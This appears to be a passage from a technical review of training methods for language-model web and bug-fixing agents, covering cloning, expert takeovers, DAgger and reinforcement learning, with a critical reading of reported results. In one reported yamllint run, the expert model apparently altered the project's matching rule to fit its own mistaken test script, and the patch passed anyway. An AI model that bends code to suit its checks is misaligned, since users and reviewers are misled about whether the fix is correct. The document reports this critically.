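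They also found that allowing more turns at test time raised success for the prompted, cloned and reinforcement-trained agents, which bears more directly on compounding error. If a cloned agent could never recover from its first mistake, extra turns would help only on runs where it hadn't yet made one. Some of its failed runs had evidently just run out of turns, but we can't tell from the averages whether the agent had been recovering from mistakes or was only slow.

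### Useful moves in failed expert runs

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, attribute the failures of cloned agents to compounding error. A WebShop example in Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, comes close to showing this directly. Asked for a black wall lamp, the expert, a GPT-3.5 model, clicked on a table lamp by mistake, noticed, and went back to search again. The student could complete the task from the beginning, but when the researchers started it on the table lamp's page, it failed to go back.

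Here the experimenter inserts a mistake, whereas the repair experiment in the theory section corrected one. This is a single case, and the mistake was the expert's rather than the student's, but a lack of ability can't explain the result, since the same student could do the same task.

Lan and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It uses expert runs that ended in failure, which ordinary rejection sampling throws away:

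1. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first clones the expert's successful runs.
2. It then attempts every training task from the start, and also from five evenly spaced points along each expert run.
3. If it succeeds from one of those points, the expert's actions up to there, followed by the student's own, make a complete successful run. When several such runs exist, the method keeps the one with the fewest expert actions.
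4. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a harmful move in between. If some later point leads to success, the student trains on the actions that got from the bad state to that success, but not on the harmful move.
5. The student trains on the chosen runs, and the cycle repeats.

Some judgements in step 4 must reflect luck, because the student makes only one attempt from each point per round. The comparison is still useful because the researchers gave the same number of attempts to a rival method, where the student attempts each task six times from the start and trains on its own successes. Both methods use the same pass-or-fail feedback and the same loss. The table includes ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, where the expert runs average 20 steps, compared with eight in WebShop.

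| Training | WebShop, 11,338 expert runs | WebShop, 2,835 expert runs | ScienceWorld, 2,120 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successful expert runs | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Adding the student's own successes | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Exploring expert failures | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

The extra gains of 4.8, 5.4 and 6.0 points are modest. If Lan and colleagues tested on 500 tasks, the size of WebShop's original test set, the 4.8-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points, though the three gains together are more convincing than any one alone. The reward and the number of attempts were the same in both methods, so they can't explain the gains. Practice in states that follow a mistake could explain them, but so could the expert actions that the method supplies for hard tasks the student couldn't otherwise solve. Many of those tasks require the agent to open the next page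 of results, while the cloned student tended to pick something unsuitable from the first page. A student that never opens the second page lacks a skill, whether or not it has already made a mistake. Lan and colleagues don't separate these two sources of improvement.

Their baselines also show that using a reward to filter the expert's runs can improve on plain cloning. GPT-4, the expert on WebShop, succeeded on 35.6 percent of tasks. A student trained to imitate all of its runs in the larger data set reached 37.2 percent, while one trained only on the successful runs reached 46.4 percent. In the smaller data set, filtering made no difference.

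### Interaction without a reward

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train agents without a reward. At each state in the demonstrations, the student proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. The researchers execute each one and record what the environment returns, such as an error message or a new page. They use these outcomes in one of two ways.

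In implicit world modelling, the student first learns to predict the page that follows each action. Ordinary cloning leaves these observation tokens out of the loss. The student then clones the expert as usual. In self-reflection, the student uses the outcomes to explain why the expert's action was better, then trains on the explanation followed by that action, mixed with ordinary demonstrations.

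| Model | WebShop: cloned | World modelling | Self-reflection | WebArena-Lite: cloned | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.6% | 56.2% | 62.2% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

All methods were trained for the same number of steps, so longer training can't account for the gains. The gains are large on WebShop, where world modelling with an eighth of the demonstrations beat cloning on the full set. On WebArena-Lite they are tiny in absolute terms. The 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 4.9 to 8.5 percent, or from 8 successes to 14.

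Seeing the outcomes of alternative actions seems to matter. In one control on WebShop, the student explained the expert's actions without seeing what any alternative would lead to, then trained on those explanations. Success fell from 47.3 to 25.0 percent, probably because the explanations contained invented facts.

These results don't fit well with a simple version of the compounding-error explanation. The student goes only one step away from the expert's path, and nobody shows it what to do next. Every action it learns to take is an expert's action in an expert's state, unlike in DAgger, where the expert demonstrates how to recover. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from making fewer mistakes in the first place. World modelling might also help after a mistake, because the pages that follow a wrong click are no longer entirely new to the student. Zhang and colleagues didn't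 test the two effects separately.

They then ran GRPO on WebShop and two other benchmarks, with the same settings for every starting model. Models that had first trained on the consequences of their own actions scored higher after GRPO than models that had only trained to imitate experts. The gap narrowed during GRPO on some benchmarks but never reversed. Starting GRPO from a model with no prior training on the task gave the worst results and unstable training, consistent with the two earlier web studies.

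Comparing reinforcement learning with a badly cloned agent can easily exaggerate its benefits. Cloned Llama-3.1-8B scores 4.9 percent on WebArena-Lite in this study and 20.6 percent in Wei and colleagues' study. Differences in the demonstrations or the set-up caused this gap of almost 16 points, which is larger than the gain Qwen made from reinforcement learning.

### Practising on imagined websites

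Practice on the real web is slow, and an agent may buy something or delete an account. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had the agent practise with a language model that simulates the website. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to predict how a page changes after an action. The agent started as a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on web trajectories. It attempted tasks on the simulated pages, and a model then judged whether the agent had succeeded. During training, real expert trajectories replaced half of the simulated ones.

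Success on WebArena rose from 15.8 to 31.0 percent. On WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses public websites such as Amazon and BBC News, it rose from 28.9 to 38.7 percent, although the final figure is 35.4 in a second table. It's also unclear how many WebArena tasks were used. Ding and colleagues say they used all 812, but their site-by-site scores for GPT-4o are identical to those that Wei and colleagues give for the 165-task set. The 15.2-point gain is unlikely to be chance in either case, since its standard error would be about 2 points on the full benchmark and 4.6 on the smaller one. However, comparing scores between the two papers is unsafe because WebRL gets 42.4 percent in one and 26.7 in the other.

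Ding and colleagues stopped each practice run after five steps and started the runs from states throughout the expert's trajectories. The agent was therefore never more than five steps from a state the expert had reached, yet its success rate nearly doubled. It can't have learned from its own long runs how to deal with mistakes that had accumulated over 20 turns.

They chose the limit because the simulator's errors accumulate. Each imagined page depends on the one before, and agents that practised on longer imagined runs did worse. Agents that trained only on imagined runs did worse than the supervised model they started from, so the real expert trajectories were essential. Some of the gain may come from more training on good demonstrations.

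### What remains of the rival explanations

One rival explanation, that developers cut the demonstrations short, is unlikely given the web results. Expert runs on WebShop average about eight steps, and those for WebArena-Lite may be about as long. Wei and colleagues also replace old pages with a short placeholder, so a complete run fits more easily into the model's context.

WebAgent-R1's gains could plausibly come from training on extra tasks. A fair test would be to write scripts for the same 647 tasks, train an agent to imitate the resulting demonstrations, and compare it with the agent that practised on those tasks. It is also hard to rule out that the cloned agent generalised poorly, since the prototypes behind the scripts may differ from the test tasks. None of these studies placed a cloned agent in states that an expert had reached on new tasks and measured how often it made mistakes.

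The reward clearly helps in some cases. In WebGPT, selecting answers with a reward model helped more than reinforcement learning. But Zhang and colleagues' results mean an agent can also gain from interaction when no reward is available. The value of failed runs is more uncertain. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, filtered cloning, which keeps only successful runs, brought Llama to a 23.0 percent success rate, solving four more tasks than ordinary cloning. Reinforcement learning, which also uses failures, reached 44.8 percent, but its starting checkpoint is unclear and the amounts of practice differed, so the results can't be compared fairly.

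The lamp example makes it plausible that errors compound in cloned web agents, with one mistake leading to states the agent wouldn't otherwise have reached, where it then fails. None of the studies measures how often this happens, or whether the advantage of practice grows with the length of the task. A rough calculation suggests that it needn't happen often to explain the gain from reinforcement learning. Suppose a task takes eight correct steps, each step goes wrong independently, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Qwen's 20 percent success after cloning then corresponds to an error rate of about 18 percent per step, and its 33.9 percent after reinforcement learning to about 13 percent. Real tasks vary in length and difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative, but a drop of that size would produce the entire gain even if the agent never learned to recover from a mistake.

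## Bug-fixing agents: an expert takes over halfway

In the web studies, practice usually gave the agent new tasks, new actions and a reward all at once. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to changing only the states. The student begins a repair, the expert takes over partway through, and the student trains on what the expert does from there. The tasks, the expert and the check on the result stay the same as in ordinary cloning, which rules out several of the rival explanations.

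The main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that human reviewers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The tasks take the same form as the six-turn bug fix described earlier. A few results come from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained tasks that each need changes to only one file. The scaffold is *SWE-agent*, which here gives the model a shell and a file editor. Runs can take up to 80 turns.

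### How the takeover works

Lauffer and colleagues call their data on-policy expert corrections. They collect and use it as follows:

1. They draw a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the task until that turn.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the run. It sees the whole history, rewritten in its own prompt and tool-call format, and nothing tells it that a different model took the earlier turns.
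4. The task's tests check the patch, and only runs that pass stay in the data.
5. A simple filter removes runs that contain the same action three times in a row, or 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
6. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the context but add nothing to the loss.

If the student submits a patch before the drawn turn, the run has no expert part and they discard it.

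Letting the expert finish produces a complete patch that unit tests can grade, unlike the single actions that DAgger collects. This approach also saves computation, because the expert processes the student's history only once. But after the takeover, the expert's choices increasingly determine the states it encounters, and DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

### Twenty-nine turns without finding the bug

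In one of their training runs, the task is to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. A user complains that it ignores a list of file patterns, although a single string of patterns works. The student's second command, a search for the word "ignore", finds the right file, `config.py`. The student opens that file and two others, rereads all three in slices of about 50 lines, and then starts over. When the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, takes over after 29 turns, the student has changed nothing and is partway through `config.py` for the third time.

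The expert reads the rest of the file and finds two places where the code accepts only a string. It writes a script that reproduces the error, changes both places, tests the result at length and submits a patch that passes.

The student had the faulty lines in its context for many turns, so it didn't lack information. It may have been unable to recognise the bug, or its rereading may have made further rereading more likely, as in the compounding-error argument. One run isn't enough to tell which. The expert needed only two more looks at the file, so the situation was recoverable, as it must be for DAgger's bound to be useful.

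The run also shows that the data can be rough. The student viewed files more than 20 times in a row, so the filter as described should have removed the run. The expert also made a mistake. Its test script used patterns without a file extension, and when these didn't match, it apparently changed yamllint's matching rule to suit the script. The patch passed anyway. Ma, Chen and colleagues point out in *From Patches to Trajectories* that every response kept for training becomes an example to imitate, including redundant loops and unfounded leaps.

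### The gain from takeover runs

The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already cloned 2,000 of Claude's runs. These came from *SWE-smith* (2025), a collection of about 50,000 training tasks with bugs inserted into real projects. Claude then took over the student's attempts at 2,308 tasks that the student hadn't trained on, and 62.3 percent of those runs succeeded. Lauffer and colleagues compared several kinds of further training:

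| Further training of the 32B student | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

The fairest comparison is between 2,000 expert runs and the half-and-half mixture, which has nearly the same number of runs. The mixture solved 23 more of the 500 tasks, a gain of 4.6 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that gain would be 3.0 points and the 95 percent interval would run from about −1 to 11. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the uncertainty depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If there were fewer than about 138 such tasks, the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance. A number that low is plausible for two models that started from the same student, but Lauffer and colleagues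 don't report it, or say how much the score varies between training runs.

Differences in the evaluation set-up affect scores about as much as the training method does. *SWE-smith* reports 40.2 percent for a 32B model trained to imitate 5,016 expert runs, but the same model scored 36.4 percent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. Their best model, which used 4,961 runs in total, is 3.6 points ahead of the retested score and level with the published one. According to *SWE-smith*, Claude, the expert, scores 58.2 percent with this scaffold, far above every version of the student.

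For the 7-billion-parameter student, the expert was the 32B model from *SWE-smith* instead of Claude. Training on takeover runs raised the student's success on SWE-bench Lite from 13.3 to 17 percent. On Verified, the student reached 20.8 percent, which Lauffer and colleagues report as a 14 percent relative improvement over cloning. This implies that cloning reached about 18 percent and solved roughly 13 fewer tasks.

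Extra tasks, a better teacher or the use of a reward can't explain these gains, because the expert runs and the main set of takeover runs didn't differ in any of these. They differ in whether the student trains on states it reached itself, but also in which part of the job it trains on. A takeover run usually skips the opening, where the agent searches for the bug, so the student gets proportionately more practice at editing, testing and submitting. One could check whether this explains the gains by cloning complete expert runs with a random number of opening turns masked, which Lauffer and colleagues didn't do. If that worked as well as training on the takeover runs, the student's own states would be irrelevant.

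GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and assigned a cause. If takeover runs had taught the student to escape the kind of rereading in the yamllint example, loops should have become rarer than after cloning. Working back from the reported percentages, about 40 of the original student's failures were loops. That number fell to about 28 after training on 3,000 expert runs and to about 29 after training on the best mixture with takeover runs. An automated judge makes mistakes, and an agent can get lost without looping, but the additional solved tasks seem to have come from something other than fewer loops.

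### When the student learns from its own actions

Lauffer and colleagues also let the students finish their own attempts, kept the runs that passed both the tests and the repetition filter, and trained each student on its own successes. The 7B student improved little, if at all, and the 32B student got much worse.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found the same problem a year earlier in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 training tasks from 11 Python projects. Using a different scaffold, OpenHands, they trained a 32B Qwen model to imitate 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised its success rate on SWE-bench Lite from 3.0 to 15.3 percent. The resulting model then attempted every training task six times and succeeded in 868 of roughly 14,600 attempts. When they retrained the original model on both the 491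 expert runs and these 868 runs, it scored only 8.7 percent. The 6.6-point drop has a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 12 points, so it is probably real.

This is surprising, because at least the first small step of training a model on its own successes follows the policy gradient, and so should raise the success rate on the training tasks. The harm must come from continuing to train on a fixed set of runs, or from what the set contains. Pan and colleagues found that successes are concentrated on easy tasks. In a later experiment, keeping at most two successful runs per task worked slightly better than keeping them all.

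Lauffer and colleagues consider bad habits the more important explanation. An agent can make 20 pointless file reads and still fix an easy bug, and training on that run makes such reads more likely. Unlike reinforcement learning with a baseline, fine-tuning on successes can't use failed runs to correct this. Results from the repetition filter somewhat support this explanation. At 32B, the filter removed only 3.6 percent of the takeover runs, yet leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0 to 36.4 percent. With a standard error of about 3 points, that drop could be due to chance. At 7B, the filter removed 8.5 percent of runs, and leaving them in lowered the score on Lite from 17 to 11 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance.

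Training on the student's part of the takeover runs, as well as the expert's, was worse still at 32B. The score fell from 40.0 to 31.8 percent, which removed nearly all the benefit. These runs passed because the expert rescued them, so the student's part can contain the mistakes that made a rescue necessary. In the yamllint run, training on that part would have taught the student to reread files for 29 turns. At 7B the same change made no difference, and Lauffer and colleagues don't explain why.

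Self-training sometimes helps, as it did for Lan and colleagues' student on WebShop. Pan and colleagues also tried it with MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed sequence of stages and so leaves it fewer decisions. After two rounds, a 7B model improved from 7.0 to 10.0 percent on SWE-bench Lite and a 32B model from 19.0 to 19.7 percent, a gain of two tasks. Both settings involve shorter runs than SWE-agent or OpenHands, so long runs may make self-training risky. But in the MoatlessTools experiment, Pan and colleagues also capped the number of runs per task and collected new attempts between rounds, either of which could have prevented the damage.

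The comparison with takeover runs matters most for the compounding-error argument. A student that trains on its own successes also trains on states it reached by itself, which should have helped if unfamiliar states were the only problem. The student seems to need better actions in those states than the ones it already takes.

### How far the student drifts from the expert

To measure covariate shift directly, Lauffer and colleagues picked 10 tasks and generated 50 runs per model. The students were the 7B and 32B models from *SWE-smith*, both of which had cloned Claude. At each turn, a separate model turned the whole history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, in which similar texts lie close together. The researchers then formed groups of 10 runs and summarised each group at each turn by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They compared student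 groups with expert groups by the Fréchet distance, whose square is usually written as

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_e \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_e - 2(\Sigma_s \Sigma_e)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term measures how far apart the centres of the two groups are, and the second measures how differently the groups spread out.

Even after cloning, the student drifted into histories unlike the expert's. The distance between them dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Different groups of expert runs stayed close to each other throughout, so run length alone doesn't explain the increase.

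This drift is not necessarily harmful. Lauffer notes in a later post, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, that the curves for the 7B and 32B students are very similar. Yet *SWE-smith* reports success rates of 15.2 and 40.2 percent for these two models, so distance from the expert doesn't determine success. Lauffer also points out that a student can move away from the expert's run without making a mistake, simply by taking another approach. A slower student would look distant too. If the expert is testing its patch by turn 30 while the student is still reading code, their histories differ even if the student later does everything the expert did.

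The measurement therefore confirms that the student reaches different states, but not that it makes more mistakes there.

### When to take over, and for how long

If mistakes compound, late takeovers should teach the student more than early ones, because the student has had longer to make mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues report that late takeovers do teach more. They grouped the takeover runs by the turn at which the expert stepped in and trained the 32B student separately on 372 runs from each group, adding 372 expert runs each time.

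| Turn of takeover | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | 31.0% |
| 7–15 | 32.4% |
| 16–30 | 32.6% |

The difference between the earliest and latest groups is 1.6 points, or eight tasks out of 500. Its standard error is about 2.9 points if the results are independent, which gives an interval from roughly −4 to 7 points. It would take about 6,500 test tasks to distinguish a difference that small from chance. The scores are also barely distinguishable from the 31.2 percent the student scored before this training. The order of the three scores fits the prediction but provides almost no evidence for it.

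*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) addresses the other question, how long the expert should stay. A cloned student attempts each task, and the teacher takes over at a random turn, either for a few turns or until the end. The base model then trains on demonstrations and takeovers together. The researchers kept the number of proposed takeovers fixed and counted all of the teacher's work, including runs that a filter later discarded. They used three benchmarks: HotpotQA, where the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions; TB-Dev, with 70 command-line tasks; and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

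| Benchmark | Turn limit | Teacher stays for | Gain over best cloned model (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 2 turns | +0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| TB-Dev | 32 | 3 turns | +5.4 points (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | 50 | Rest of the run | +1.1 points (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

The researchers did not filter any of these takeovers for success. They chose the length shown for each benchmark after seeing the test results, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The gains also don't rise steadily with the turn limit. The simplest version of compounding error would suggest that they should, but the models and tasks differ too much for a proper test.

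The TB-Dev result is the most informative because having more training tasks can't explain it, an explanation that was hard to exclude for WebAgent-R1. The cloned models trained on up to 15,209 tasks with one demonstration each. The takeover model did better even though its final training used only 760 tasks, each with a demonstration and a three-turn continuation.

Short takeovers came close to full ones on two of the benchmarks. On TB-Dev, three-turn takeovers scored 0.6 points lower than full ones (the interval for the difference was −6.2 to 5.0). On ALFWorld, three-turn takeovers scored 3.8 points lower than full ones, and five-turn takeovers scored 1.8 points lower. A single turn was usually too little. On TB-Dev, it scored 7.8 points lower than three turns, perhaps because one action rarely shows how to recover from a bad situation.

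When the researchers kept only the successful takeovers, accuracy fell by 0.25 points on HotpotQA and rose by 1.2 on ALFWorld, both within the error. This filtering doesn't save the teacher any time, since the teacher has already done the work. Having the teacher continue only the runs that the student had failed cut the cost by 30 percent on HotpotQA, with a loss of half a point, and by 42 percent on ALFWorld, with no clear loss. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the takeover runs that passed the tests and never tried including the failures, so it isn't known whether filtering would give the same result for bug fixing.

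The same study shows that how well a student predicts the expert in the expert's own states can be a poor guide to how well it performs the task. On HotpotQA, the cloned models' loss on unseen demonstrations was almost always lowest after one pass through the data, but their success rate kept improving for at least two more. Choosing the version with the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

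Takeovers also compared well with the fully on-policy methods. On ALFWorld, three-turn takeovers raised success in unfamiliar households from 71.5 to 77.2 percent with 0.67 hours of GPU time. On-policy distillation, starting from the same cloned student, reached at most 72.9 percent in 9.9 hours. On HotpotQA, GRPO matched the accuracy of one-turn takeovers but needed about four and a half times as much compute. The students in these two comparisons had only 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The HotpotQA comparison also stops when GRPO catches up, so it doesn't show which method would do better with more compute.

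## Bug-fixing agents: four training recipes under one scaffold

Lauffer and colleagues compared takeover runs mainly with cloning. On the same kind of task, Li and colleagues tested cloning, GRPO, on-policy distillation, and a version of DAgger adapted to agents. All four methods use the same scaffold, but they differ in how much data they use and how they filter it, which makes cloning and DAgger harder to compare.

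The students are the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, and the teacher is Qwen3-Coder-30B. The training tasks come from SWE-Gym, with 100 held back for testing. The main test is SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues could run only 466 of its 500 tasks because the environments for the other 34, all from the plotting library Matplotlib, wouldn't build. The scaffold is OpenHands, which gives the agent a shell, a file editor and a command for declaring the job finished. Each attempt is limited to 100 turns and 64,000 tokens of history.

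### A coin toss at every turn

Their version of DAgger works like this:

1. At each turn, the teacher reads the history so far and writes the action it would take.
2. A weighted coin decides who acts. With probability $\beta$ the environment executes the teacher's action. Otherwise the student writes its own action, and the environment executes that instead.
3. The result joins the history, and the first two steps repeat until the attempt ends.
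4. The researchers throw out attempts that end without a valid patch, but they keep patches that fail the tests.
5. The student trains on the teacher's action at every turn, including the turns on which the student acted.
6. The updated student starts another round with a lower $\beta$. Over the five rounds, $\beta$ is 1.0, then 0.8, then 0.6 for the last three.

Suppose the student acts on the second turn of the six-turn bug fix and opens the wrong file. The teacher's action for that turn was to open the right file, so the student trains on that action. On the third turn, the history given to the teacher includes the wrong file, so the teacher's next action shows the student how to recover from the mistake.

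Unlike in the original algorithm, the teacher's share of the turns doesn't shrink towards zero, and the first round contains no student actions. Averaged over the five rounds, the student takes about 28 percent of the turns. Even in the later rounds, it acts for only 1.7 consecutive turns on average, and only about one in 40 of these stretches lasts five turns or more. The student therefore learns what to do shortly after making one or two mistakes, but it would hardly ever see a state like the one after 29 turns of the yamllint run.

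Li and colleagues also tried a variant in which the student starts an attempt alone and the teacher finishes it. They drew the length of the student's part from 0 to 40 turns, favouring longer ones as training went on. This resembles the random takeovers that Lauffer and colleagues used, but the teacher also supplied an action for every turn in the student's part, and the finished patch didn't have to pass the tests.

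### How the recipes scored

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher completes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with a coin toss | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Cloning alone achieves 73 percent of the best recipe's gain for the smaller student and 71 percent for the larger one. DAgger adds 4.4 and 6.4 points over cloning, or about 20 and 30 tasks. If the results were independent, the 95 percent intervals for these differences would run from about −1 to 10 points and from 1 to 12. Because both students improved, chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the true benefit could be anywhere from very small to nearly as large as cloning's. On the 100 held-back SWE-Gym tasks, DAgger solved two more than cloning with the smaller student and seven more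 with the larger one.

The remaining gaps are too narrow to rank the other recipes with any confidence, including the two mixed methods. In one, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns, while in the other a coin flip returns control to the teacher after a turn or two. If mistakes compound over many turns, one might expect the student to learn more from practicing in the situations that longer stretches lead to. The coin-flip method scored higher, by 2.8 and 2.5 points, but differences of that size could easily be chance. Another possible explanation is that the teacher gives worse advice after the student has acted alone for many turns.

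### Learning to submit

Much of cloning's success comes from getting the agent to submit a patch at all. The untrained 4B agent submitted one in only 52 percent of its attempts, while the cloned agent did so in 98 percent. The task counts below are calculated from Li and colleagues' percentages.

| 4B agent | Solved | Submitted a wrong patch | Never submitted | Success among submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
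| Untrained | 52 | 191 | 223 | 21% |
| Cloned | 107 | 348 | 11 | 24% |
| On-policy distillation | 109 | 350 | 7 | 24% |
| DAgger | 127 | 329 | 10 | 28% |

Cloning made the agent's submitted patches only slightly more likely to be correct. If the untrained agent had submitted as often as the cloned one, and its extra patches had been as good as the rest, it would have solved about 21 percent of the tasks, a gain of roughly 10 of the 12 points that cloning added. This probably overstates the effect of submitting more often, because an agent is more likely to run out of turns on a hard task.

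The assumption has some basis, though. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a cloned bug-fixing agent further with reinforcement learning, and early in that training about a fifth of the agent's runs hit a limit before it submitted anything. When the code was graded as it stood at the cut-off, 24.3 percent of those runs had already fixed the bug. The agent had kept writing and rewriting tests instead of submitting its work.

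Compounding error is a plausible explanation for an agent that never stops, and may sometimes be the right one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, though, training on ordinary demonstrations mostly fixed the problem, even though the demonstrations included no states the student had reached itself.

DAgger improved the patches themselves. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a main cause to each failure. The cloned 4B agent submitted about 71 patches with syntax or runtime errors and about 83 to the wrong file, while the DAgger agent submitted about 52 and 65. Patches that ran and changed the right file but didn't solve the problem rose from about 194 to 212. An agent that reruns its code and responds to the error message should submit fewer broken patches, so the drop in syntax and runtime errors fits the idea that DAgger teaches recovery. However, an agent that writes better code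 the first time would produce the same drop, and each of these changes is small enough that chance could explain it.

Li and colleagues also give causes for the runs that ended without a submission, but their percentages don't fit the number of runs. They report that the history outgrew the context limit in 57.5 percent of such runs after DAgger, and conclude that limited context is the main remaining obstacle. However, DAgger left only about 10 runs without a submission, so each one counts for about 10 percentage points and 57.5 percent is impossible. Likewise, for cloning, they attribute 0.5 percent of about 11 runs to a failure to edit anything. The percentages may come from a different set of runs or contain mistakes. Even if they were right, the conclusion would be doubtful, because about 329 of the DAgger agent's 339 failures were wrong patches that it submitted.

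### More than the states changed

Moving from cloning to DAgger should change only the states the student trains on, but this experiment also changed the number of runs and how they were selected. The cloned student trained on only the 684 of the teacher's 2,338 runs that passed the tests. For DAgger, the teacher supplied actions in 2,560 attempts over the five rounds, and the student trained on every attempt that ended in a valid patch. The teacher did about the same amount of work in both cases, but the DAgger student probably trained on more than three times as many runs, including some on tasks that the teacher couldn't solve.

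Running the same five rounds with $\beta$ fixed at 1, so that the teacher always acts, would settle how much this matters. That would be cloning with the same filter, amount of data and training schedule as DAgger, so any remaining advantage for DAgger would have to come from the student's own states. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

Their data-scaling results don't settle it either. On a fixed subset of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the 4B student trained with DAgger eventually solved 26, while the cloned one peaked at 20 and slipped to 19 with more training. Li and colleagues match the methods by "effective samples", which they don't define. If the cloned student trained on the same 684 runs throughout, longer training repeated those runs, whereas DAgger kept supplying new ones. The cloned student may just have needed more demonstrations.

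Song and colleagues used more and better demonstrations. They trained the same released 4B model to imitate about 12,600 successful runs by two stronger teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and it solved 27.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the 27.3 percent that Li and colleagues reached with DAgger. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Song and colleagues used a different scaffold and allowed up to 150 turns and twice as much history. Still, a developer who can obtain many good demonstrations may be able to get much the same improvement without collecting any states that the student reaches itself.

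The takeover experiment on the 32-billion-parameter student is some evidence to the contrary, because it showed a similarly uncertain gain with nearly equal amounts of data and the same filter.

### Divergence from the teacher during training

Li and colleagues looked for covariate shift more directly by measuring how far the 4B student diverged from the teacher in states the student had reached on its own. At several points in training, they had the student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks and averaged the per-token reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, which on-policy distillation is designed to reduce.

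For cloning, the average started at about 0.27, fell to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. A value of 0.27 means that the tokens the student wrote were typically about 31 percent more probable under the student than under the teacher, and 0.10 means about 11 percent. Both mixed methods fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. On-policy distillation fell more slowly and was still at 0.126 after about 3,000 effective samples.

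Under cloning, the student's distance from the teacher fell and then rose late in training. Li and colleagues interpret the rise as covariate shift, since the student never trained on the states it was now reaching. But the earlier fall is hard to reconcile with a strong form of that explanation. At the lowest point, cloning had brought the student as close to the teacher, in the student's own states, as either mixed method did, using only the teacher's runs.

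Overfitting could also explain the rise. A student trained repeatedly on a few hundred runs may memorise their details and start to differ from the teacher everywhere, including in states the teacher would reach. Measuring the divergence on fresh teacher runs as well would distinguish the two explanations. If it rose there too, the student's own mistakes would not be the cause. Plotting the divergence by turn would also help, since an average over the whole run can't show whether the gap widens during the run.

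### A weak trial of reinforcement learning

GRPO raised the two students' scores by 0.4 and 0.5 points, which is two more tasks solved for each. This is a poor test of reinforcement learning. The agents practised on only 293 tasks, and with 32 tasks per update, three passes made fewer than 30 updates. The agents also had not been trained on demonstrations first, so most of their attempts received no reward.

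The small number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers got much larger gains from training on the same collection. The tasks come from *SkyRL-v0*, a 2025 post by Cao, Hegde and colleagues about training agents with about 300 tasks. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later used the 293-task set to train the same two Qwen3 models as Li and colleagues.

| Reinforcement learning on about 300 tasks | 4B student | 8B student |
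|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 11.2% → 11.6% | 7.7% → 8.2% |
| Cao, Hegde and colleagues | not tested | 3.6% → 9.4% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 14.8% → 21.2% | 9.6% → 18.0% |

The gains of 6.4 and 8.4 points in the last row are too large to be chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that drops any task on which all eight attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps collecting attempts until it has a full batch of useful ones. They also had 32 processors, newer and faster than the four Li and colleagues had, and they let the 8B model reason at length before acting. They don't isolate the effect of any of these differences. The 8B model's untrained scores range from 3.6 to 9.6 percent, so only the gains can be compared across rows, and only loosely.

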